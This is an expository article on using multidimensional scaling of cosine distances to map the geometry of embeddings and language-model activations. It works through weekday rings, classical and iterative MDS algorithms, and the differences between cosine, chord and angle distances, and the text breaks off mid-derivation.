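# Multidimensional scaling of cosine distances between embeddings: recovering the geometry of learned representations

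## Embeddings, cosine similarity and the idea of recovering a shape

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) is a family of statistical methods that turn a table of distances into a map. Given only the distances between a country's towns, MDS produces a layout of points that looks like the country, though it may be rotated or mirrored. Psychologists developed the methods in the 1950s and 1960s to map things whose distances can't be measured physically. They asked people how alike two colours or two faces seemed and treated the answers as distances. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) credits Roger Shepard's 1980 work with providing a formal basis for the idea that mental representations are points in a space where distances match people's judgments of similarity.

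Researchers now draw the same kind of map for neural networks. They compute the distances directly from the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words, sentences and images. The usual measure is cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings. If the days of the week form a ring on the map, that may reflect how the model arranges them, but the ring alone does not prove it.

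### Where the vectors come from

An embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, that a trained model uses to represent an input. As early as 1957, Charles Osgood and his colleagues described words by three ratings, for pleasantness, intensity and control. In such a scheme, "heartbreak" is the point (2.5, 5.7, 3.6). In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) trace modern embeddings to Osgood's representation of words as points and to the linguistic observation that words with similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings.

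The simplest way to use that observation is to count, for every word, which other words occur near it. Word2vec, a method from 2013, instead trains a small classifier to predict whether one word will occur near another, and its users keep the classifier's weights as embeddings. These vectors typically contain between 50 and 1,000 numbers. No single number has a clear meaning, which is a good reason to study the distances between vectors instead of their coordinates.

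Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, so "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the computer device. Text-embedding models, which companies offer for search and recommendation, turn a whole phrase or sentence into a vector. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) used an OpenAI model that returns 3,072 numbers for each input.

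A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new vector for every token, called the token's activation. An activation is identified by its layer and token position, so a 30-token sentence in a 32-layer model has 960 activations.

The activation at "Monday" also depends on the words before it, so a single sentence is a poor sample of how the model represents Monday. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts inside language models, states that recovering a concept's geometry requires observations from diverse contexts. The common remedy is to average over contexts. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) represents "red cube" by the mean vector of pictures of scenes that contain a red cube. MDS maps of these means show a partial grid of colours and shapes, which is clearer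 for text than for images in CLIP, a model that embeds both.

### From vectors to a table of distances

Three formulas do most of the work. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

|a| = √(a · a)

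cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with real counts from Wikipedia. The entries record how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near a word. "Cherry" has the vector (442, 8, 2), "digital" has (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" has (5, 3982, 3325). The dot product of "digital" and "information" is 12,254,481, their lengths are about 2,371 and 5,188, and the cosine is 0.996. The cosine of "cherry" and "information" is 0.018. Subtracting each cosine from one fills a square table, the dissimilarity matrix:

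| | cherry | digital | information |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 0 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| digital | 0.982 | 0 | 0.004 |
| information | 0.982 | 0.004 | 0 |

Straight-line distance would have placed "digital" closer to "cherry" (2,404 units) than to "information" (2,833 units), because "information" has larger counts and so a longer vector. Cosine ignores length, which in count vectors mostly reflects how common a word is. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* gives another reason to prefer cosine, that straight-line distance becomes unreliable in spaces of many dimensions. This reason is weak, because the two measures rank all pairs identically once every vector has length one.

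An MDS program receives only the dissimilarity matrix, not the original coordinates, so its map cannot recover any information that the chosen distance left out.

### Order, topology and distance

To say that a map has recovered a shape can mean several things, and the claims differ a good deal in strength.

The modest claim is that the items appear in the right order, with the days in calendar sequence or the years from early to late. This doesn't imply anything about their spacing. Even so, the order is informative for the week, because seven items can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, and only one of those matches the calendar.

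Topology concerns what survives stretching and bending, so a topological claim is that the items lie along a line, around a loop or in separate clusters. Modell and colleagues embedded every date of the year, and the dates trace out a loop. There are only seven weekdays, so they form a loop only if other inputs fill the gaps between them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) looked for inputs that would land between two days. They tried clock times, sentences expressing hesitation between two days, and ordinary web text, but none of these systematically filled the gaps.

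The strongest claim is that the distances themselves match, up to a choice of unit, which mathematicians call an isometry. A representation can preserve the order without preserving the distances. Modell and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the years 1900 to 1999 lie along a curve in nearly perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. However, the later years are farther apart than the earlier ones. A logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year OpenAI released GPT-2, fits the spacing with a correlation of 0.99. Modell and colleagues tried that scale after plain years had failed to fit, so the result is more useful as a description of the spacing than as a test of the scale.

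### The days of the week, step by step

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, put 49 questions to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The questions had the form "What day is two days after Monday?", with one for each combination of seven starting days and seven intervals. For each question, they recorded the activation in layer 28 of 32 at the last token, just before the model answers. Each day of the week is the answer to seven questions, and they averaged those seven activations to get one vector per day.

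The next step is to make a table of cosine distances, with seven rows and seven columns covering 21 distinct pairs of days. If the seven vectors were evenly spaced around a circle centred on the origin, neighbours would be about 51 degrees apart. Monday's cosine distance would be 0.38 to Tuesday and Sunday, 1.22 to Wednesday and Saturday, and 1.90 to Thursday and Friday. Every other row would contain the same numbers, shifted along. The real spacing is fairly close to even, as Gupta and colleagues measured 44 to 60 degrees between neighbours in the plane where the days differ most.

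In the last step, MDS maps the seven days as points on a page, placing them so that their distances match the table as closely as possible. A ring puts every pair in the right order of nearness. Wurgaft and colleagues got a ring, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday, and Thursday on the far side. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) traces such loops to the training text, where how often two months occur together depends on the interval between them.

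Instead of cosine distance, Wurgaft and colleagues measured straight-line distances between the averages and lengths along a smooth curve they had fitted through them. The clean ring came from the lengths along the curve, while the straight-line distances gave a warped one. The curve deserves some suspicion because the fitting procedure forces it to close on itself, so lengths along it describe a loop regardless of what the model does between Monday and Tuesday.

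The evidence for the order of the days is stronger. Gupta and colleagues averaged each day's representation over 20 everyday sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train". The shortest round trip through the seven averages visited the days in calendar order. In Llama, this order held at every layer they checked, from 2 to 28.

### The choices behind the map

Before that ring appeared, someone had to choose the layer, the token, what to average, whether to subtract a mean, which distance to use and how many dimensions to plot.

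What a map shows depends on both the layer and the token from which the activations are taken. In a question about two days after Monday, the activation can be read at the word "Monday" or at the end, where the answer is due. Gupta and colleagues could recover the day perfectly at the weekday's own token from layer 2 onward. At the answer position, they succeeded 12% of the time in layer 2, slightly worse than guessing, and accuracy did not pass 80% until layer 18. A map of the answer position in layer 2 would therefore be a meaningless scatter, even though the model already represents the day at the weekday's token. The token also affects how to average the activations. It makes sense to group those at "Monday" by the day the question mentions, and those at the end by the day that answers it.

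Individual activations can lie far from their average. In web text, Gupta and colleagues found that activations for a single day of the week scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, compared with a gap of 0.90 between neighbouring days. Most of this scatter was a shift shared by all seven days. When the researchers put each day name into the same passage and subtracted the mean of the seven resulting vectors, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven distinct clusters appeared.

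Centring, or subtracting a mean, matters particularly for cosine distance because moving all the vectors by the same amount changes the angles between them as seen from the origin, even though the straight-line distances between them stay the same. For example, suppose all seven vectors in the idealised ring gain a common component at right angles to the ring and three times its radius. The cosine distance from Monday to Tuesday drops from 0.38 to 0.04, and from Monday to Thursday from 1.90 to 0.19. Every cosine distance shrinks tenfold, so the map keeps its shape. A common component tilted towards one side of the ring would distort the map.

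A two-dimensional plot can hide a ring or make it look simpler than it is. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles of weekdays in GPT-2 and the open model Mistral 7B. The circles usually showed best in the second and third principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most after the first. The first component tracked something like intensity, so a plot of the first two could have missed the circle. When Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral's weekdays in three dimensions, the ring that had looked round in two dimensions turned out to weave up and down.

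### What researchers want from the map

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to break a trained network down into variables and the steps that operate on them. A circle of weekdays looks like such a variable, and Engels and colleagues tested whether models use it as one. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they replaced one day's position on the circle with another's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation.

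A map might also help with steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations during computation. Wurgaft and colleagues moved Llama's activation in a straight line from one day to another, and probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. When they followed the fitted curve instead, the answers passed through the days in sequence.

The picture alone does not justify either use. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the same sort of curve at layer 2 instead of layer 28, the output barely changed near each day and changed abruptly between days, which fits seven separate states better than a continuous ring. GPT-2 has a weekday circle but answers only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, whose months also form a circle, uses base-ten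 addition to work out what comes six months after August. It adds six and eight to get 14, then converts that to February, instead of going round the circle.

A ring in a map made from cosine distances may reflect a variable that the network computes with. It may equally be a trace of the training text that the network never uses, or a product of the fitted curve and the chosen layer, and the map would look the same in each case.

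## How multidimensional scaling turns distances into coordinates

To map the seven days of the week, MDS starts from the 21 distances between them. Classical MDS finds the coordinates in a single calculation by converting the distances into dot products. Metric MDS starts from a rough layout and adjusts it until the distances on the map match the given ones as closely as possible. Non-metric MDS also adjusts a layout, but it tries to match only the order of the distances, from the closest pair to the farthest.

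*Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) traces the problem of finding points from their distances to Carl Borchardt in 1866. Isaac Schoenberg published a solution in 1935, Gale Young and Alston Householder gave an early clear account in 1938, and Warren Torgerson made it a practical method for psychologists in 1952. Many statisticians still call classical MDS Torgerson scaling. In 1962, Roger Shepard extended the idea from distances to their ranks, and in 1964 Joseph Kruskal introduced the measure of misfit that most programs still use.

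### From distances to dot products

Suppose that items i and j sit at the points xᵢ and xⱼ. Multiplying out the squared distance between them gives

d²ᵢⱼ = |xᵢ|² + |xⱼ|² − 2 xᵢ · xⱼ

We need the dot product at the end, because a full table of dot products determines the points up to a rotation or reflection. We can remove the two squared lengths by averaging if the origin is at the mean of all the points. We can put it there because distances don't depend on the origin.

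If we average the formula for d²ᵢⱼ over every j while keeping i fixed, the dot products cancel, because points centred on the origin add up to zero. This leaves |xᵢ|² + m, where m is the mean squared length of all the points, as the mean of row i in the table of squared distances. Similarly, the mean of column j is |xⱼ|² + m, and the mean of the whole table is 2m. Subtracting the row and column means from d²ᵢⱼ and adding the table mean leaves −2 xᵢ · xⱼ, and multiplying this by −½ gives the dot product.

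This operation is double centring. In matrix notation it is

B = −½ H D₂ H, with H = I − (1/n) 11ᵀ

where D₂ is the table of squared distances, n is the number of items, I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a table filled with ones. Multiplying by H on one side subtracts the column means, and on the other side the row means.

Three points on a line are enough to see it work. Put P at 0, Q at 1 and R at 3, so the distances are 1, 2 and 3. Their squares, with the row means, are:

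| Squared distances | P | Q | R | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10/3 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5/3 |
| R | 9 | 4 | 0 | 13/3 |

The mean of all nine entries is 28/9. For the pair P and R, double centring gives −½ (9 − 10/3 − 13/3 + 28/9), which is −20/9. The full result is:

| B | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 16/9 | 4/9 | −20/9 |
| Q | 4/9 | 1/9 | −5/9 |
| R | −20/9 | −5/9 | 25/9 |

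The mean of 0, 1 and 3 is 4/3, so the centred positions are −4/3, −1/3 and 5/3. Every entry of B is the product of two centred positions. The entry for P and R is indeed −4/3 times 5/3, or −20/9.

### From dot products to coordinates

If the points lie on a line, we can find their positions by taking the square roots of the diagonal entries of B and working out the signs. In more dimensions, each dot product combines several coordinates, and the eigenvectors of B separate them.

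Multiplying a square table by a column of numbers produces a new column, usually with different proportions. An eigenvector is a column whose proportions stay the same, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which each entry is multiplied. The column (−4, −1, 5) is an eigenvector of the table B above. The first entry of the product is (16/9)(−4) + (4/9)(−1) + (−20/9)(5) = −56/3, which is 14/3 times −4. The other two entries are multiplied by the same factor, so the eigenvalue is 14/3. The other two eigenvalues are zero because every row of B is a multiple of the same row.

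An eigenvector can have any length, so by convention we scale it to length one, here by dividing (−4, −1, 5) by √42. Multiplying the result by the square root of the eigenvalue, √(14/3), gives the centred positions −4/3, −1/3 and 5/3. Mardia and Riley (2021), in *The Classical Multidimensional Scaling Revisited*, show that for points on a line, the only non-zero eigenvalue is the sum of the squared distances divided by the number of points, which here is (1 + 4 + 9)/3 = 14/3.

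The square root appears because of a standard fact about symmetric tables. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the eigenvectors, each of length one, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on are their eigenvalues, then

Bᵢⱼ = λ₁ v₁ᵢ v₁ⱼ + λ₂ v₂ᵢ v₂ⱼ + …

The right-hand side is the dot product of two points, where point i has coordinates √λ₁ v₁ᵢ, √λ₂ v₂ᵢ and so on. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every item, which gives one axis of the map. Its eigenvalue is the sum of the squared coordinates along that axis, which measures how far the items spread in that direction. For a flat map, the program keeps only the two largest eigenvalues. Seven days spaced evenly around a circle of radius one have two eigenvalues of 3.5 and five of zero, so a flat map reproduces their straight-line distances exactly.

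When the dropped eigenvalues are not zero, the map is an approximation. Classical MDS gives the approximation with the least strain, the sum of squared errors in the dot products. Kassab (2019), in *Multidimensional Scaling*, sets out this theorem, which holds for any dissimilarity matrix and any number of dimensions. *Minimax Optimality of Classical Scaling Under General Noise Conditions* (2025) proves that when the true distances are Euclidean but measured with noise, no other method can guarantee a better rate of recovery in the worst case. This result does not apply when the true distances are not Euclidean.

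### Why the map is the same as PCA

Principal component analysis starts from the vectors and finds the directions along which they vary most. Classical MDS produces the same map when its input is the straight-line distances between those vectors.

Write the vectors as the rows of a table X and subtract their mean. PCA looks for directions v of length one that satisfy

XᵀX v = λ v

because XᵀX is the covariance table of the data, apart from a constant factor. It then plots the items at Xv, their positions along v. Multiply both sides of the equation by X:

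XXᵀ (Xv) = λ (Xv)

XXᵀ is B, the table of dot products between items, so Xv is an eigenvector of B with the same eigenvalue, λ. Its squared length is vᵀXᵀXv = λ. Classical MDS scales each eigenvector of B to length √λ, and Xv already has that length, so the coordinates agree apart from the sign of each axis. If two eigenvalues are equal, as with the evenly spaced week, the two maps may also differ by a rotation.

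The two routes differ in cost. For twelve months with 3,072 numbers each, the covariance table has 3,072 rows and B has twelve.

Classical MDS of straight-line distances produces the same plot as PCA, so agreement between the two is not extra evidence for the shape. MDS can add something only if it uses other distances, such as cosine distances or the path lengths used in Isomap, or if it fits the distances with one of the iterative methods below.

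### Distances that fit no map

If the numbers in a table aren't the Euclidean distances between any set of points, double centring still produces a matrix B, but B has at least one negative eigenvalue. A negative number has no real square root, so the corresponding axis cannot be drawn.

Kassab shows that a dissimilarity matrix exactly fits some arrangement of points in Euclidean space, of any dimension, if and only if B has no negative eigenvalue. If such an arrangement exists, B equals XXᵀ, so for any column v, vᵀBv is the squared length of Xᵀv and can't be negative. An eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue would make it negative, so B can't have one. Conversely, if every eigenvalue is zero or positive, the recipe above constructs the points.

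With three items, the criterion is the triangle inequality, which says that no side is longer than the other two together. With four, distances can satisfy this inequality even when no points in Euclidean space have those distances. In an example from Kassab, three items are 2 apart from one another and a fourth is 1 away from each of them. The first three must form an equilateral triangle, and the fourth would have to be at the midpoint of all three sides at once, which is impossible.

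Because of this contradiction, the double-centred matrix B has a negative eigenvalue. Its eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and −¼, and the fourth item's diagonal entry, which should be a squared length, is −3/16. The two-dimensional map reproduces the triangle correctly but places the fourth item at its centre, 1.15 from each corner instead of 1.

Mardia and Riley derive the error in each distance on the map. The squared dissimilarity of two items minus their squared distance on the map equals the sum of λ(vᵢ − vⱼ)² over the dropped eigenvectors, so dropping a positive eigenvalue shortens distances and dropping a negative one lengthens them. Their example uses train times between five Yorkshire stations, including the wait for the next train. Headingley to York takes 71 minutes directly but only 54 via Leeds, with 23 minutes to Leeds and 31 from there to York. The eigenvalues are 3210, 1439, 61, 0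 and −964. On the map, Leeds and York are 45.5 minutes apart instead of 31, almost entirely because of the negative eigenvalue. A map of embeddings could contain an error this large without looking odd, so a classical MDS plot should include its eigenvalues, including the negative ones.

The simplest remedy is to set the negative eigenvalues to zero. A two-dimensional map already does this, since it uses only the two largest eigenvalues. Setting the negative ones to zero gives the closest match to the dot products but not to the distances, and the difference grows with the number of dimensions. Tsang and Pereira (2014), in *Taking all positive eigenvectors is suboptimal in classical multidimensional scaling*, analysed a table of 296 items with 103 positive eigenvalues. The error in the distances fell up to five dimensions and then rose, and it was larger with all 103 dimensions than with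 three.

Sonthalia, Van Buskirk and colleagues (2021), in *How can classical multidimensional scaling go wrong?*, derived a formula for this error and saw the same fall and rise across several kinds of non-Euclidean distance. Each positive eigenvalue increases the distances on the map. The negative eigenvalues of the original table would offset part of that increase, but clamping removes them, so the distances keep growing as dimensions are added. Classifiers trained on the coordinates also became less accurate.

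Another remedy adds the same constant to every dissimilarity between two different items. Cailliez (1983), in *The analytical solution of the additive constant problem*, proved that a large enough constant always makes the distances Euclidean and gave a formula for the smallest one. The statistics program R offers this correction as an option. In Kassab's example, the smallest constant is about 0.37. The triangle then has sides of 2.37, and the fourth item lies exactly at its centre, 1.37 from each corner.

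However, the repair reduces the ratio of the long distances to the short ones from 2 to 1.73. A very large constant would make all pairs almost equally far apart and hide the shape the researcher was looking for.

### Metric MDS and stress

Metric MDS compares distances with distances instead of going through dot products. Kruskal's measure of misfit, stress, is

stress = √( Σ (δᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ d²ᵢⱼ )

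where dᵢⱼ is the distance on the map, δᵢⱼ is the given dissimilarity in whatever unit fits best, and the sums run over all pairs. A perfect map has a stress of 0.

Classical and metric MDS fit different targets, so they differ in how they flatten items that need more than two dimensions. With Euclidean distances, classical MDS projects the points onto a plane, which can shorten distances but never lengthen them. Metric MDS can move points apart to make up for a lost dimension. *rCOSA* (2016), which describes a clustering package, notes that the result is a nonlinear mapping that usually preserves large distances.

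Kruskal called a stress of 0.2 poor, 0.1 fair, 0.05 good and 0.025 excellent. Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw (2022), in *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R*, object to applying these labels mechanically, mainly because stress rises with the number of items. A map of 365 dates shouldn't have to meet the same threshold as a map of seven weekdays. They suggest shuffling the dissimilarities many times, mapping each shuffled table, and comparing the stress of those maps with the real stress. For one set of nine ratings, the real stress was 0.241, and about 29% of the shuffled tables had stress that low or lower.

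Programs also report stress on different scales. *Convergence of SMACOF* (De Leeuw, 2024) gives a stress of 0.011 for a well-known map of colours, but its formula omits the square root. On Kruskal's scale the stress is 0.105, which is fair rather than excellent. According to its documentation, the Python library scikit-learn by default omits both the square root and the denominator in metric MDS, so multiplying all the distances by ten multiplies the reported stress by a hundred.

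No general formula gives the layout with the lowest stress. *Minimum-Distortion Embedding* (Agrawal, Ali and Boyd, 2021) points out that classical MDS and PCA are among the few mapping problems that can be solved exactly and quickly. For most others, programs have to search for a solution.

The standard search is SMACOF, short for "scaling by majorizing a complicated function". To move item i, draw a line from each other item through i and mark the point on it that lies at the correct distance from that other item. The new position of i is the average of all these marks and its own old position. All items move at once, and the program repeats the step until the stress stops falling. For a layout centred on the origin, the rule is

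new xᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ (δᵢⱼ / dᵢⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)

Louis Guttman proposed this rule in 1968. De Leeuw proved in 1977 that it never increases the stress, using an argument called majorisation. Multiplied out, the sum of squared errors is

Σ δ²ᵢⱼ + Σ d²ᵢⱼ − 2 Σ δᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ

The given dissimilarities fix the first term. The second is a convex quadratic function of the coordinates. The last term is the difficult one, because every distance in it contains a square root.

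Let y be the current layout. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large a dot product can be, implies that

dᵢⱼ ≥ (xᵢ − xⱼ) · (yᵢ − yⱼ) / |yᵢ − yⱼ|

Putting the smaller right-hand side into the last term produces a new function that is never below the true error and equals it at the current layout. The new function is bowl-shaped, so its lowest point, which is Guttman's update, is easy to compute. Moving to that point cannot increase the true error. On the colour data, de Leeuw needed 51 steps, while a three-dimensional map of nine Dutch political parties took 778.

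### Local minima and where to start

Because SMACOF never increases the stress, it can stop at a local minimum instead of the best map. The three points P, Q and R have a perfect map on a line, but suppose the program starts with them in the order Q, P, R. One SMACOF step moves them to −1, −2/3 and 5/3. The next step leaves them there, because on a line the update depends only on the order of the points. The distance from P to Q is now 1/3 instead of 1, and the stress is 0.31. To reach the perfect map, P would have to pass through Q, which would first raise the stress.

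In a plane, P could move around Q. De Leeuw cites his own proof that a layout that leaves an available dimension unused is a saddle point, so some change to the layout would reduce the stress. SMACOF can't find that change if it starts from such a layout, because its steps never add a dimension. In *Yet Another Smacof*, De Leeuw (2025) warns that negative eigenvalues can leave the classical map with too few dimensions, and a program that starts from that map then produces a final map with too few as well.

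A common precaution is to run the search from many random layouts and keep the result with the lowest stress. Mair and colleagues tried this on similarity ratings of twelve countries. The classical start gave a stress of 0.2185 and the best of 100 random starts gave 0.2178, a negligible improvement. However, layouts with nearly equal stress can have different shapes, so they recommend comparing the layouts from all the runs rather than keeping only the one with the lowest stress. In *Yet Another Smacof*, de Leeuw is less fond of random starts and recommends computing one or more good starting layouts. The approaches are easy to combine, and a ring is more trustworthy if it appears from every start than if it appears only once.

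Default settings often follow neither recommendation. In scikit-learn 1.9, MDS runs once from a random layout, whereas earlier versions ran four times. The developers plan to make the classical start the default in version 1.10.

We can occasionally prove that a map is the best one. If the map may use as many dimensions as the data could need, which is one fewer than the number of items, then any map that small changes cannot improve is the best overall. De Leeuw found that the best map of the colour data has only two dimensions even when more are allowed, so the flat map is optimal. The map of the Dutch parties failed the same check, so a better one may exist.

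### Non-metric MDS: keeping only the order

People can usually tell that orange is more like red than green is, but they probably can't say how many times more. Shepard proposed using the order of the dissimilarities and ignoring their sizes. With cosine-based distances, it is similarly unclear which formula gives the right sizes. Non-metric MDS avoids this problem because every formula that puts the pairs in the same order produces the same map.

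The program alternates between two steps. First, it keeps the points fixed and replaces the dissimilarities with target distances that are as close as possible to the distances on the map but never decrease as the dissimilarities increase. Then it moves the points to bring their distances closer to those targets, for instance with a SMACOF step.

Suppose that four pairs, listed from most to least similar, are 1, 3, 2 and 4 apart on the map. The middle two distances are in the wrong order, so both get their average as a target, and the targets become 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4. Stress measures the gap between targets and map distances, here √(0.5/30), or 0.13. This version needs the denominator because without it a program could reach a perfect score by shrinking the whole map to a point.

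Freer targets are easier to hit. Mair and colleagues mapped the correlations between eight intelligence tests in four ways:

| What the program may do to the dissimilarities | Stress |
|---|---|
| Multiply them all by a constant | 0.227 |
| Multiply them and add a constant | 0.080 |
| Apply a smooth rising curve | 0.070 |
| Change them freely, keeping the order | 0.015 |

The same data go from worse than poor to better than excellent on Kruskal's scale. A low stress value in non-metric MDS is therefore weaker evidence for a shape than the same value in metric MDS, and a study that reports stress should say which version of MDS it used.

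Ranks alone can fix a map closely if there are enough points. With only three points, P, Q and R, the order of the distances might tell us that Q is closer to P than to R. If P is at 0 and R is at 3, Q could then be anywhere between 0 and 1.5. But as points are added, the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of unknowns. Fifty items on a flat map have 100 coordinates. They form 1,225 pairs, and comparing every pair with every other gives about 750,000 inequalities. Each inequality rules out some layouts, and together they leave the points very little room to move. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (2016) uses a similar count to explain why comparisons might carry enough information, then proves a result of this kind.

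Shepard argued for this by imagining infinitely many points that fill a region. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal and External Unfolding* (2023) recounts that Matthäus Kleindessner and Ulrike von Luxburg proved it for growing finite samples only decades later. They showed that as the points fill a region of space, any two layouts with the same ranks become alike except for position, rotation, reflection and scale.

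Embeddings may not meet the condition in that proof, because vectors scaled to length one lie on the surface of a sphere and do not fill a region of the surrounding space. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) notes that the earlier results do not immediately carry over to this case. Small sets are a more common problem. If seven weekdays form a ring whose distances are all in the right order, any day can move slightly without changing any strict inequality between distances. Non-metric MDS can therefore support a claim about the order of the days but not about the precise gaps between them.

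### What the distances leave open

Shifting, rotating or mirroring a set of points leaves every distance unchanged, so no version of MDS can recover position, orientation or handedness. A map of Europe with Lisbon in the east can fit the distances as well as the usual one. On a map of the weekdays, Monday's place at the top and the clockwise direction of the week are arbitrary.

By convention, classical MDS puts the mean at the origin and the direction of greatest spread along the first axis, but the sign of each axis remains arbitrary. The R Project warns in its documentation that the same data may produce mirror images on different computers. SMACOF doesn't fix the rotation either, so two runs can produce maps that look different but have identical distances. Before comparing such maps, Mair and colleagues rotate, reflect, shift and resize one to fit the other, which is called Procrustes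 alignment.

Non-metric MDS also cannot determine scale, because it uses only the rank order of the distances. Doubling every distance on a map keeps that order the same, so the method cannot show that the ring of weekdays is larger in one layer of a model than in another.

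## Cosine distance, chord distance and angle

MDS takes its table of distances as given, but a cosine is a similarity, and there are three common ways to turn it into a distance. For two vectors at an angle θ, they are

cosine distance = 1 − cos θ

chord distance = √(2(1 − cos θ)) = 2 sin(θ/2)

angle = θ, in radians

If we scale both vectors to length one, their tips lie on a circle of radius one. The angle is the length of the arc between the tips, and the chord distance is the length of the straight line between them. Cosine distance is half the square of the chord. For two vectors at a right angle, the cosine distance is 1, the chord 1.41 and the angle 1.57.

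Papers name these distances inconsistently. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, notes that "cosine distance" usually means 1 − cos θ. *Hilbert Exclusion* (2016), a paper on faster similarity search, warns that the term has no single meaning and that some authors use it for the angle. It then uses √(1 − cos θ), which is the chord length divided by √2. Fischer and Ma (2024), in *Sailing in high-dimensional spaces*, give the formula for the chord but call it the geodesic distance, which on a sphere is the arc length. Two papers that both report "cosine distance" may therefore have used different distances.

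### Which of the three are true distances

Take three vectors in a plane, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees:

| | 0° to 45° | 45° to 90° | Sum of the two steps | 0° to 90° directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.586 | 1 |
| Chord distance | 0.765 | 0.765 | 1.531 | 1.414 |
| Angle | 0.785 | 0.785 | 1.571 | 1.571 |

The cosine distances from the middle vector to the other two add up to less than the cosine distance between those two. This violates the triangle inequality, so no three points on a map can have these distances.

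van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, trace the failure to the shape of the function. Near zero, 1 − cos θ curves upwards like a parabola, so halving a small angle divides the cosine distance by about four. Two half-steps then add up to only half of the whole step. The same thing happens whenever one vector lies between two others that are close together, which is the usual situation when a concept such as time or temperature traces a smooth curve through a model's vectors.

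The angle always satisfies the triangle inequality. Any three vectors fit into three-dimensional space, and Euclid proved that where three flat faces meet at a corner, any two of the face angles add up to more than the third. Two cosines therefore limit the third. By Schubert's formula, if the cosine is 0.9 between Monday and Tuesday and between Tuesday and Wednesday, it is at least 0.62 between Monday and Wednesday. If the first two cosines are 0.5, the third can be as low as −0.5.

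Like the distances in Kassab's four-item example, angles can satisfy the triangle inequality even when no Euclidean map can reproduce them as distances. Suppose four vectors lie in a plane at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Neighbours are π/2 apart and opposite vectors are π apart, so on a map the point for 90 degrees would have to be midway between the points for 0 and 180 degrees. The point for 270 degrees would have to be at the same midpoint, but it should be π away from the point for 90 degrees.

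Only the chord is a Euclidean distance in every case. For two vectors u and v of length one,

|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2 u · v = 2 − 2 cos θ

so the chord is the ordinary straight-line distance between the scaled vectors. Classical MDS of chord distances therefore gives the same map as PCA of the length-normalised vectors, and it has no negative eigenvalues apart from rounding errors. A researcher who has a table of cosine distances can repair it by taking the square root of every entry. The missing factor of √2 changes only the unit of the map.

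### Twelve points on a clock face

Suppose that twelve vectors of length one point at the hours on a clock face, 30 degrees apart. The distance between two hours depends only on the angle θ between them, so we can write −½ times its square as a sum of waves:

−½ d² = a₀ + a₁ cos θ + a₂ cos 2θ + a₃ cos 3θ + …

Double centring removes the constant a₀. If two hours sit at θᵢ and θⱼ on the dial, every other wave splits into two products:

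cos k(θᵢ − θⱼ) = cos kθᵢ cos kθⱼ + sin kθᵢ sin kθⱼ

Each product multiplies one column of numbers by itself, so the columns cos kθᵢ and sin kθᵢ are eigenvectors. With twelve points and k below six, each column has squared length 6, so wave k contributes two eigenvalues of 6aₖ.

For the chord distance, −½ d² = −1 + cos θ. This contains one wave, with a₁ = 1, so two eigenvalues are 6 and the rest are zero.

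For cosine distance, we square 1 − cos θ and use the identity cos² θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ:

−½ (1 − cos θ)² = −¾ + cos θ − ¼ cos 2θ

The first wave is the same as before and again gives 6 and 6. The second wave adds two negative eigenvalues of −1.5.

The squared angle needs infinitely many waves, because it has a sharp corner at 180 degrees, where the shorter way round the clock switches sides. Fourier's formula says that the weight of wave k in θ² is

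(1/π) ∫ θ² cos kθ dθ, taken from −π to π

Integrating by parts twice gives 4(−1)ᵏ/k², and so

−½ θ² = −π²/6 + 2 cos θ − (2/4) cos 2θ + (2/9) cos 3θ − (2/16) cos 4θ + …

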